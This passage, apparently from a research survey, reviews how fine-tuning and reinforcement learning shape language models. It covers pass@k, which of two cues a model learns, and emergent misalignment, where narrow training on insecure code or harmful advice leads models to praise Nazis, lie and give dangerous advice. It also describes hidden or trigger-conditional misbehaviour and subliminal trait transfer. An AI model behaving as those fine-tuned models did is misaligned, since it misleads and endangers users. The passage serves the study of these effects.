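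One of their examples shows how much cross-entropy and coverage can differ. Suppose a certain answer occurs once in 10,000 cases, and a model trains on 1,000 examples that happen not to include it. The best fit to those examples gives this answer a probability of zero. Because the answer can occur, the cross-entropy is infinite, even though the model lacks coverage in only one case in 10,000.

The guarantee assumes some model of the chosen kind matches the data distribution exactly. It is useful for a task only if the pretraining data contain good answers to it. The guarantee also describes the model that fits the data best, which is not always the one gradient descent finds. For a simple class of models trained with one pass of SGD, the guarantee again depended on the length of the answers unless the gradients were normalised. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes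 got worse during training while the fit to the data kept improving.

Coverage explains why greedy accuracy was a poor guide for the parity transformers. If a reference always gives long answers and a model gives them 10% of the time, the ratio of their probabilities is 10, so Cov_N is zero for every N above 10. But a developer who looked only at the model's greedy answers would think it was guessing.

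### Giving a model the derivation, or taking it away

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by changing a model's coverage before reinforcement learning. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The problem asks how many pairs of integers (x, y) between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117.

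Clay and colleagues trained one copy of the model on the correct derivation, left another unchanged, and trained a third to make the derivation less likely. They then applied reinforcement learning with either a sparse reward, which gave credit only for the right final answer, or a dense reward, which also gave partial credit for five intermediate steps. The table shows how often each copy solved the problem in 128 attempts.

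| Reward | Trained on the derivation | Unchanged | Trained away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Sparse | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Dense | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

With a sparse reward, the result depended heavily on where the model started. The dense reward removed the difference between the first two copies. Some of the unchanged model's solutions combined steps differently from the reference derivation. Clay and colleagues conclude that, with a sufficiently detailed reward, a model can learn behaviour that the base model almost never shows.

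The table supports a weaker claim. The unchanged model already solved the problem in about one attempt in 25, while the copy that started at 0% never solved it under either reward. The dense reward taught that copy some of the intermediate steps, and its average reward rose to about 0.6. Training it away from the derivation may also have damaged related skills, so low coverage might not be the only reason it failed. All copies were trained and tested on the same problem, so the results don't show whether they learned anything they could use on other problems.

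Clay and colleagues also rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. With a sparse reward, the probability of producing it rose from 3.5% to 99.9% for Qwen2-7B and from 0.5% to 10% for Qwen3-1.7B, but stayed at zero for Qwen3-8B. A reward for partial matches brought Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%. The starting probability matters a great deal but does not determine the outcome, since of two models that started at around 4%, one ended at 10% on the mathematics problem and the other at 99.9% on the quotation.

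A base model's existing tendencies can influence training even when the reward carries no information. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics prompts, and its mathematics scores went up. The same kind of training cut OLMo 3's score on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%. Their explanation is that a model produces its most probable answers most often, so a random reward reinforces those answers most often, whether they are right or wrong.

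### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever does more than make existing behaviour more frequent. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports Yue and colleagues' (2025) finding that models trained with reinforcement learning do much better than their base models at pass@1, but the base models often catch up when k is large. This suggests that the base models could already produce the solutions but rarely did.

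Pass@k can be misleading when answers are easy to guess. On parity, two random guesses give a pass@2 of 75%, so a high pass@k is not evidence that a model can compute parity. Qu makes the same point about any task with few possible answers and recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of successful attempts.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the model is first fine-tuned on written solutions. They pretrained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning directly to copies saved along the way. On school mathematics, a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens improved from about 2% to about 18% at pass@1, and its pass@32 also rose substantially, though some early runs did not improve at all. When they fine-tuned the model on written solutions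 beforehand, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They argue that fine-tuning on solutions narrows what the model tries, and that earlier studies attributed this effect to reinforcement learning instead.

A model's pass@32 can rise without the model gaining a new ability. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@32 is about 28%. If training raises the success rate to 20%, its pass@32 is above 99%, even though the model could already solve the problem before training. Yue and colleagues' finding concerns larger numbers of attempts, so both results could be right.

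Bansal and colleagues also found that the base model's pass@k predicted how well it would do after reinforcement learning. On harder competition problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the model's size did. The larger model started with a higher score but gained no more than the smaller one.

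Qu distinguishes between whether a base model has the individual skills a solution requires and whether it sometimes produces complete solutions. His test uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 58213 gives 82135 and then 12135. Each problem asks for a sequence of two to four operations that includes both.

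Three small models learned F and G separately, to near-perfect accuracy, without seeing them combined. When each model then tried 150 combined problems 64 times each, none solved any, so each model's average success rate was probably below about 0.03%. After reinforcement learning with a reward for fully correct solutions, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B remained at zero, while Gemma-3-1B reached 48%.

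The training logs show at least part of the reason for the difference. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. These few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on. The two Qwen models first needed a small amount of teaching. After training on 100 examples of combined operations, they solved about 5% of the problems per attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45% for one and 31% for the other.

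Gemma's result can support either side of the dispute. Its success rate on the test problems rose from too low to detect to nearly half, which most people would call a new ability, but the reward could only reinforce solutions that the model had already produced by chance. Qu also cites Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that models with the separate skills could learn to combine them through reinforcement learning and use the combinations in new settings. Qu's own results suggest that this works when the model can reach some complete solutions during training, and that having the separate skills is not enough. The evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks, where successes are easy to count.

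Testing skills separately can also wrongly suggest that a model lacks a skill the task needs. Qu trained other copies on F alone and then on 300 combined examples, so G appeared only as part of a longer sequence. These copies failed almost every test of G on its own. But they solved between 0.1% and 0.5% of the combined problems per attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 17% and 40%.

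## Which of two equally predictive cues a fine-tuned model uses

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes gives. But a model may give two kinds of answer that earn the same reward, because each follows a different cue in the prompt and the cues agree throughout training. Researchers study this by building training data in which two cues agree on all or nearly all examples, so that a network can get the right labels by using either. They then test the network on examples where the cues disagree. The network "prefers" a cue if its outputs follow that cue on these examples.

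The cue that the researchers want the network to use is the target cue, and the other is the spurious cue. Some experiments add a few counterexamples, which are training examples where the cues disagree and only the target cue gives the right label. (The software raters' 200 mistakes are counterexamples of this kind, but they count against the intended solution.)

### The same examples from different starting weights

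English questions provide a simple test. To turn "The dog has slept" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb "has" to the front. The rule could be to move the main clause's auxiliary or to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules give the same question for "The dog has chased the cat that hasn't slept". For "The dog that hasn't slept has eaten", the main-clause rule gives the correct question, "Has the dog that hasn't slept eaten?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Hasn't the dog that slept has eaten?"

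McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks from scratch on questions that fit both rules, with 100 random starts for each network design. LSTMs, which read one word at a time, nearly always moved the first auxiliary, and in a typical run they chose the main-clause auxiliary for 1% to 5% of the test questions.

Other designs behaved differently. GRUs, which many engineers treat as interchangeable with LSTMs, chose the main-clause auxiliary 78% of the time with one kind of attention and 1% of the time without attention. Limiting the range of an LSTM's internal values raised its rate from 5% to 43%. For one design, the rate ranged from 17% to 90% depending on the random seed, which set both the starting weights and the order of the examples. So even among networks trained from scratch, neither rule was consistently easier to learn.

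In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) gave similar examples to pretrained networks and to small networks trained from scratch. They also tested passive sentences, where the correct rule moves the object to the front and a simpler rule moves the second noun phrase. The table shows how often each network moved the right word or phrase when the rules disagreed.

| Network | Starting weights | English questions | English passives |
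|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Random | 11% | 5% |
| One-layer transformer | Random | 7% | 4% |
| T5 | Pretrained | 87% | 100% |
| mT5 | Pretrained | 99% | 100% |
| BART | Pretrained | 96% | 100% |
| mBART | Pretrained | 59% | 80% |

All the networks did well on sentences like those in their training data. When the small networks did not follow the correct rule, they generally followed the simpler one. The pretrained networks learned in a fraction of one pass through the data, compared with 15 to 20 passes for the small networks.

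The pretrained networks were much larger than those trained from scratch, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the test with the same large networks, starting from random weights. At their best point in up to 500 passes through the training data, these networks chose the right auxiliary in 40% to 50% of English questions and the right object in 25% to 30% of passives. Size alone therefore does not explain the pretrained networks' results, but the large random networks did not consistently follow the simpler rule either. The small networks' strong preference for that rule did not extend to larger networks trained from scratch.

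mT5's pretraining text probably contained very few statement-question pairs that showed which rule was correct. In a sample of 118 million sentences from that text, Mueller and colleagues found 13 adjacent pairs consisting of a statement with at least two auxiliaries and the matching question, none of which distinguished the two rules. They estimate that mT5 saw about two pairs that did, among nearly four billion English sentences. However, the text probably contained many questions of the correct form without the matching statement, and a network might choose the output that most resembles them. Mueller and colleagues think this unlikely, because the networks also produced many ungrammatical sentences.

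### More pretraining, fewer counterexamples

Comparing pretrained networks with random ones doesn't show how much pretraining the change requires. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on 30 billion words.

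They fine-tuned each version on 20 classification tasks that each paired a grammatical cue with a surface cue. In one task, the main verb ended in "-ing" in exactly those training sentences where "the" came before "a". Other surface cues were sentence length and whether the sentence was in title case. The score ran from −1, for a model that always followed the surface cue, to 1, for one that always followed the grammatical cue.

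Without counterexamples, only RoBERTa-base consistently tended to follow grammatical cues, and it still followed the surface cue much of the time. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 10, 30 or 100 of every 10,000 training examples with counterexamples. The table shows roughly how many counterexamples it took for models to follow the grammatical cue more often than the surface cue overall.

| Words of pretraining text | Counterexamples per 10,000 training examples |
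|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Around 0 |

These results combine all the tasks, and individual pairs of cues differed a good deal. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples but strongly favoured title case. Surface cues are therefore not always the easier ones for a language model.

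Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to detect each cue separately. Most did so almost perfectly, and even models with little pretraining did so for many grammatical cues. They interpret this as evidence that a model first learns to represent grammatical features, and needs far more pretraining before it uses them when another cue predicts the label equally well. Alternatively, one cue may be much easier to detect than the other even though models detect both almost perfectly, and further pretraining may reduce that difference. When accuracy is close to 100% for both cues, it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

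### Measuring how easy a cue is to read

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a feature from a model's internal representations while the model's weights stay fixed. Extractability is how easily a probe can predict the feature. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure it by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations.

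Suppose Alice knows both the representations and the labels, and Bob knows only the representations. Alice sends the labels in blocks. For the first block neither of them has a trained probe, so each of K possible labels costs log₂ K bits. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap and confident mistakes are expensive. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at examples t1, t2, …, tS, the description length is

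L = t1·log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(y_(t_i + 1), …, y_(t_(i+1)) | x),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples. Here x stands for the representations and y for the labels.

The table shows this calculation for two cues with 1,000 yes-or-no labels. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Examples in block | Probe trained on | Probability, cue A | Bits, cue A | Probability, cue B | Bits, cue B |
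|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Nothing | 50% | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 examples | 90% | 15 | 50% | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 examples | 99% | 3 | 60% | 147 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 examples | 99% | 9 | 99% | 9 |
| Total | | | 127 | | 356 |

The final probes are equally good, but cue B takes almost three times as many bits because its probe needs more examples. This description length depends on the model whose representations the probe uses, unlike the length of a program that computes the cue from the raw text.

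In one experiment by Voita and Titov, probe accuracy ranked two sets of labels in the wrong order. They compared real parts of speech, such as noun and verb, with labels assigned at random to each word. On the lowest layer of ELMo, an early language model, a probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%) because it could memorise each word's label. But the random labels took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones.

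### Extractability and evidence

Probes often find grammatical information in models that still follow simpler cues after fine-tuning. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) explains this by how easily each cue can be extracted after pretraining and what share of the fine-tuning data are counterexamples to the spurious cue. Together these predict which cue a fine-tuned model uses. The easier the target cue is to extract compared with the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the model needs to use the target cue.

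*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same holds when the training signal is a reward. GPT-2 was fine-tuned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm, to continue the openings of film reviews. A sentiment classifier rewarded positive continuations when the target cue was present and negative ones when it was absent.

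In one task, the target cue was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the spurious cue was an opening "A". Most training prompts began "A film review:", which contains both cues, or "Movie review:", which contains neither. The counterexamples began "A movie review:" and required a negative continuation. Prompts with only the target cue, which began "Film review:", appeared only in testing.

Cruz and colleagues measured each cue's extractability before the reinforcement learning, in a version of GPT-2 already partly trained on film reviews. They divided the spurious cue's description length by the target cue's, so a higher ratio means the target cue is easier to extract relative to the spurious one. The table gives four of their six cue pairs. The last column is the share of counterexamples the model needed to get a high reward on prompts containing only the spurious cue.

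| Target cue | Spurious cue | Target, bits | Spurious, bits | Ratio | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening dash | 907 | 171 | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 174 | 113 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Opening dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 159 | 897 | 5.64 | None |

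There were about 24,600 training prompts, so the shares of 1%, 5% and 50% are about 250, 1,200 and 12,300 counterexamples. The first and last rows use essentially the same two cues with the roles swapped. The model used the dash without any counterexamples when the reward depended on it. When the reward instead depended on whether the number of spaces was even, a parity, the model kept following the dash until half the prompts were counterexamples.

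The 50% figure does not show that the model learned this parity. The counterexamples stopped it from using the spurious cue but may not have taught it to use the right one. They contain only the spurious cue, and their right continuation is always negative, so a model that ignores both cues and always writes something negative gets them all right. When half the training prompts are counterexamples and another quarter contain neither cue, this policy is right on 75% of the training prompts. Cruz and colleagues suggest the model did this, because the reward fell sharply on prompts with both cues.

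Prompts with only the target cue are a stricter test, and the results were mixed. More counterexamples helped in the task with ratings out of ten. In most of the other tasks, the model did not generalize from the rest of the data to a combination missing from its training. In the task that rewarded the dash, it responded correctly even without counterexamples.

Each experiment also involved only one pair of cues, whereas real prompts contain many. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the trained model did badly on prompts with neither cue, so the results apply only to successful training. They argue that developers would do the same. They got similar results with a larger GPT-2, but took the description lengths from the smaller model. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and its reward came from a fixed sentiment classifier, a much simpler signal than human approval.

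The evidence about extractability is also correlational. Lovering and colleagues note in their own summary that they did not establish that extractability causes a model to use a cue. One test would be to train a model on an intermediate task that makes a particular cue easier to extract, then see whether the model uses that cue more after fine-tuning. Warstadt and colleagues came close to this by changing the amount of pretraining while keeping the fine-tuning tasks fixed, but more pretraining changes many other things about a model.

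### The same preference from scratch

Networks trained from scratch also use the easier of two cues. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built inputs of 100 numbers that contained two cues. One predicted the label 90% of the time. The other was no more reliable, and often less, but they made it more available by scaling up its contribution to the input.

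Networks relied more on the amplified cue when both cues were equally reliable, and with enough amplification they relied on it even when it was less reliable. Because some use of the second cue is justified when the cues are correlated, Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. At 64 times the strength and 85% reliability, networks used the amplified cue more than the best classifier would. This bias was larger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear ones. A kernel calculation for two-layer networks, similar to the one that treats fine-tuning as a small change to the weights, gave the same contrast between linear and ReLU networks.

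The same pattern appeared in ResNet-18, an image classifier, when it predicted a label from the colours of a circle and a square. It relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour predicted the label better.

Hermann and colleagues also cite Hermann and Lampinen (2020), who found that networks given two equally predictive image features usually came to represent the one that a linear classifier could read more accurately before training. Lovering and colleagues found much the same for language models, except that the relevant starting point was the pretrained model. So the preference for the easier cue seems to transfer from training from scratch to fine-tuning, but the ranking of the cues does not. The position of an auxiliary is easier to use than its role in the sentence for a small LSTM with random weights, but harder for mT5.

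### Reusing an ability that almost fits

Pretraining can also favour the wrong solution. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance, having either written those abilities into the weights or taught them with artificial data. In one case, the network could count how often one letter occurred in a string, and the fine-tuning task was to count another.

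Suppose a pretrained network can already count the letter a and is fine-tuned to count b. If every fine-tuning string has exactly two more b's than a's, the network can get every answer right by counting a and adding 2. On a string with five a's and one b, it would then answer 7 instead of 1. This shortcut is easier to learn than counting b only because the network can already count a. If it were trained from random weights, there would be no reason for counting a to be easier.

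Jain and colleagues call such an ability weakly relevant, because adapting it solves the fine-tuning examples but not the task in general. A strongly relevant ability also works on new examples. They found that fine-tuning often left the original ability in place and added a small transformation on top. They call this transformation a wrapper, and adding 2 would be one.

Several tests supported this. Removing a few weights or neurons could restore a network's original behaviour. A linear probe could still read the original answers from the fine-tuned network. When further training made the old ability useful again, the network recovered it within a few gradient steps. Jain and colleagues found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories, but these models are also small. The fine-tuning used the low learning rates that are common in practice, which may themselves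 favour small changes.

When two policies earn the same reward, the one closer to the base model's behaviour isn't necessarily the one that generalises correctly. A wrapper can also hide a policy without removing it, so later training on an apparently unrelated task might bring the policy back.

### When more pretraining does not help

The results for RoBERTa might suggest that enough pretraining stops models from relying on shortcuts. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) tested models that answer questions about a passage for seven shortcuts, such as expecting a short answer or one that appears near words from the question. For each shortcut, they divided the test questions into those where it works and those where it doesn't, and compared the model's accuracy on the two groups. They made the same comparison for human annotators, because some questions are harder for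 everyone.

Models with more pretraining data or more weights mostly relied less on shortcuts. Moving from the base to the large version of RoBERTa gave the biggest reduction, 1.2 points on average. The exceptions were RoBERTa-large for answer length and RoBERTa-base for a shortcut involving names of people and places. Mikula and colleagues speculate that more pretraining may make models more likely to use some shortcuts, for instance by making them better at finding names. T0, a model trained on many tasks but not on this dataset, was affected by shortcuts even more than models fine-tuned on the dataset.

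The fine-tuning data also mattered. When Mikula and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on questions that people had written to fool an earlier model, RoBERTa-large relied less on every shortcut except those where its reliance was already at the human level. When they fine-tuned the same base model on trivia questions, it relied more on all seven shortcuts.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training Is Right for You* compares pretrained models with models trained from scratch. It finds, as a rule of thumb, that pretraining helps models extrapolate to new kinds of input but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data. This seems to conflict with the results on English grammar. One possible explanation is that predicting text gives a model constant practice with grammatical structure, so pretraining made the target cue in those experiments easier to use. For most pairs of cues, pretraining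 does not favor one over the other in this way, and better representations of both would not determine which one the fine-tuned model uses.

Nearly all of these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, far smaller than those that companies now deploy, so their counterexample counts may not apply to current models. But a large language model can still face the same problem. In an example from *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, researchers fine-tuned one to distinguish code from prose, but all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English. When they tested it on English code and Spanish prose, it sorted them by language. Language models see plenty of code and prose in pretraining, so this one could probably tell them apart, but nothing in its fine-tuning data showed which distinction the researchers wanted. Including some English code or Spanish prose would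 have shown this, but developers would first have to notice that the two cues coincide.

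## Why narrow fine-tuning can produce broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning examples can also leave open how widely a behaviour should apply. If every example is a medical question with a harmful answer, the data fit a policy of answering every question badly as well as they fit a policy of answering only medical questions badly. Language models often learn something close to the broader policy.

Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning can produce broad misbehaviour, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws and no warning about them. The resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts, gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*) and suggested electrocution as a cure for boredom (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The original rates of misaligned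 answers were 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The effect largely disappeared when the training requests explained that the flawed code was for a security course.

Before publication, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the researchers rated the actual results highly surprising.

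### Training a model to misbehave in one domain only

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, compared the two policies in the same pretrained model. This required a model that had learned only the narrow policy, which ordinary fine-tuning did not produce. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't help much. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. At about a twelfth, the general misalignment vanished, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

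What worked was a penalty on changed behaviour elsewhere. Training minimised

(loss on the bad medical advice) + β · (KL divergence from the original model on other subjects).

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the original model answers a financial question safely 99% of the time and harmfully 1% of the time, and fine-tuning changes these rates to 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.99·ln(0.99/0.60) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.40), or about 0.46, compared with zero for no change. A large β penalises such a change heavily, while changes on medical questions are not penalised. The penalised model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

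So the model can learn the narrow policy, but it doesn't by default. Soligo and colleagues trained narrow and general versions in three ways, all at the model's middle layer. Two used LoRA corrections, one of rank 1 and the other of rank 32. The third used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations on every prompt.

### Efficiency and stability

A solution is more efficient if it reaches a lower training loss for a given size of weight change. Soligo and colleagues measured efficiency by multiplying each learned change by a range of factors and recording the loss on the medical data for each factor. The general solution typically reached its lowest loss with a smaller change than the narrow solution did, and its lowest loss was also lower.

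Stability is how well a solution keeps its low loss when noise disturbs it. If x is the learned change and y is random noise perpendicular to it, the disturbed version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y.

At ε = 0.6, for example, 80% of the learned change remains. In all three set-ups, the same level of noise raised the loss more for the narrow solution than for the general one. When Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty from a narrow model and kept training it on medical data, it reverted to the general solution. They also report that the general direction affects the model's predictions for pretraining text more than the narrow one does.

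Some of this advantage is built into the comparison, because the penalised model had to satisfy two goals and so was likely to have a higher loss on the medical data. A more demanding test would be to look for a narrow solution that fits the harmful data equally well without a penalty. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, partly tried this with bad financial advice. They varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, hoping that some runs would behave better outside financial advice at a similar or lower training loss. They found no meaningful difference, though they acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same solution.

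Surprisingly, a model that misbehaves everywhere fits medical data better than one that misbehaves only on medical questions. One possible reason is that the narrow policy has to recognise medical questions, and each one it misses adds a lot to the training loss. Suppose it recognises 98% of them and gives the harmful answer a probability of 95% on those, but only 0.1% on the ones it misses. The general policy gives the harmful answer a probability of 90% every time. The narrow policy's average probability is higher, at 93%, but its training loss, the average of −ln p, is also higher, at 0.19 compared with 0.11 for the general policy.

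This explanation remains a conjecture. Language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and a policy could treat doubtful cases as medical without praising a dictator. The training data may also have contributed, because GPT-4o wrote the bad advice from a short instruction to be subtly harmful. The effect of that instruction may be easier for a model to learn than an exception for every other subject.

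### A small change in weights and a large change in behaviour

This experiment comes closer than the others discussed so far to providing the evidence required for the argument from learnability. It measures which of two policies that fit the same data is easier to reach when training starts from the same pretrained weights. Extractability is a way to compare cues rather than policies, and the theory of rank-1 fine-tuning gives only an upper bound on training time.

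The general solution was easier, but it changed the model's behaviour more. Its KL divergence from the original model was about twice the narrow solution's, on both medical and general questions. A developer therefore can't predict which solution fine-tuning will produce by asking which would change the model's answers least. A small change to the weights can alter answers on every subject, and limiting the effect to one subject can require a larger change to the weights.

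For the software raters, the conjecture about recognising medical questions would suggest that a model is less likely to learn to answer correctly except where raters will be mistaken, because it would have to recognise those exceptions. The conjecture would not make the model less likely to learn to always sound confident, since that requires no such recognition.

An efficient solution need not appear first in training, either. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. The paper also reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly in families with more than 200 billion weights. Other teams have produced it in models of 14 billion weights with different data, so the low count may be due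 as much to the training data as to model size.

### Whether pretraining is the cause

Pretraining might have given the model a compact representation of bad character, which fine-tuning then strengthens. Training a network with random weights on the same 6,000 examples would not be a useful control, because such a network cannot write coherent advice and so would learn neither policy. The representation could also come from instruction and safety training, since most of these experiments start from models that had already gone through it.

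Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. The differences between the model's activations in the two readings pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

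This is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning uses something already in the model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the intervention did not separate that behaviour from the broad misbehaviour. Nadaf used one instruction-tuned model and did not establish whether pretraining produced the directions.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, came closer to a pretraining control by using artificial data. They pretrained the network GPT-2-small from scratch on tasks with two equally coherent answers, arbitrarily labelling one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They then trained it to give aligned answers everywhere, and finally to give misaligned answers in one domain and task. When they raised the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, the spread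 of misalignment to other domains roughly doubled on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task it stayed between 15% and 18%.

The pretraining data can therefore affect how far a narrow change spreads, at least for a task the network has not learned well. The change spread more widely for tasks the network had learned well, possibly because it used the same computation for them in every domain. The spread also did not depend on a concept of harm, because nothing made the misaligned answers worse than the aligned ones.

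The evidence from real language models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues used a pretrained model's activations on test questions to predict how harmful its answers would be after instruction training and harmful fine-tuning. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmfulness between questions. The instruction-tuned model's activations predicted harmfulness about as well, so the comparison does not show which training stage matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a set of models that differ only in what their pretraining text says about AI alignment. Fine-tuning them all on the same bad advice would be a more direct test, and the paper lists the influence of pretraining on emergent misalignment as future work.

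### How general the general solution is

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that fine-tuning activates a single evil persona. Before harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far each model's activations on 822 test prompts were from its average activation on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the best layer, so harmfulness is probably less predictable for individual prompts than this correlation suggests.

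The format of the data mattered too. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the direction associated with misalignment after training on medical advice was similar to the one for financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but not to the one for insecure code (−0.04). When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical-advice direction reduced the rate to 1.3%.

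These results are evidence against a single direction shared by every misaligned model, but they don't contradict Soligo and colleagues' result for medical advice. Both link the outcome to the model before fine-tuning, which is where Li and colleagues measured distance. Their argument against personas is less convincing. They instructed four models to be evil and found almost no correlation with distance on average, but the individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so the models differed widely.

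Other results cast doubt on harm as the common factor. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports misaligned answers after fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences (5.9% of coherent answers) and on scatological ones (4.5%). *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Models had seemed to recover quickly when trained on good examples, but most of this recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways.

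A model's misbehaviour can also look narrower than it is. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, including one about being bored on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation. Misalignment was below 0.4% on ordinary questions but 22.3% when an instruction asked for answers formatted as code. A score of zero on general questions, like the penalised medical model's, is therefore not enough to show that a solution is narrow.

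### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The training examples in emergent misalignment contain something objectionable, whereas in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that do not mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists. The student becomes more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

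Cloud and colleagues explain this by the weights that teacher and student share. A simplified version of the argument uses the linear approximation to fine-tuning. Let the student's weights be θ0 and the teacher's θ0 + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On input x their outputs differ by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by η·J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The overlap between this step and Δ is

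η·‖J(x)Δ‖²,

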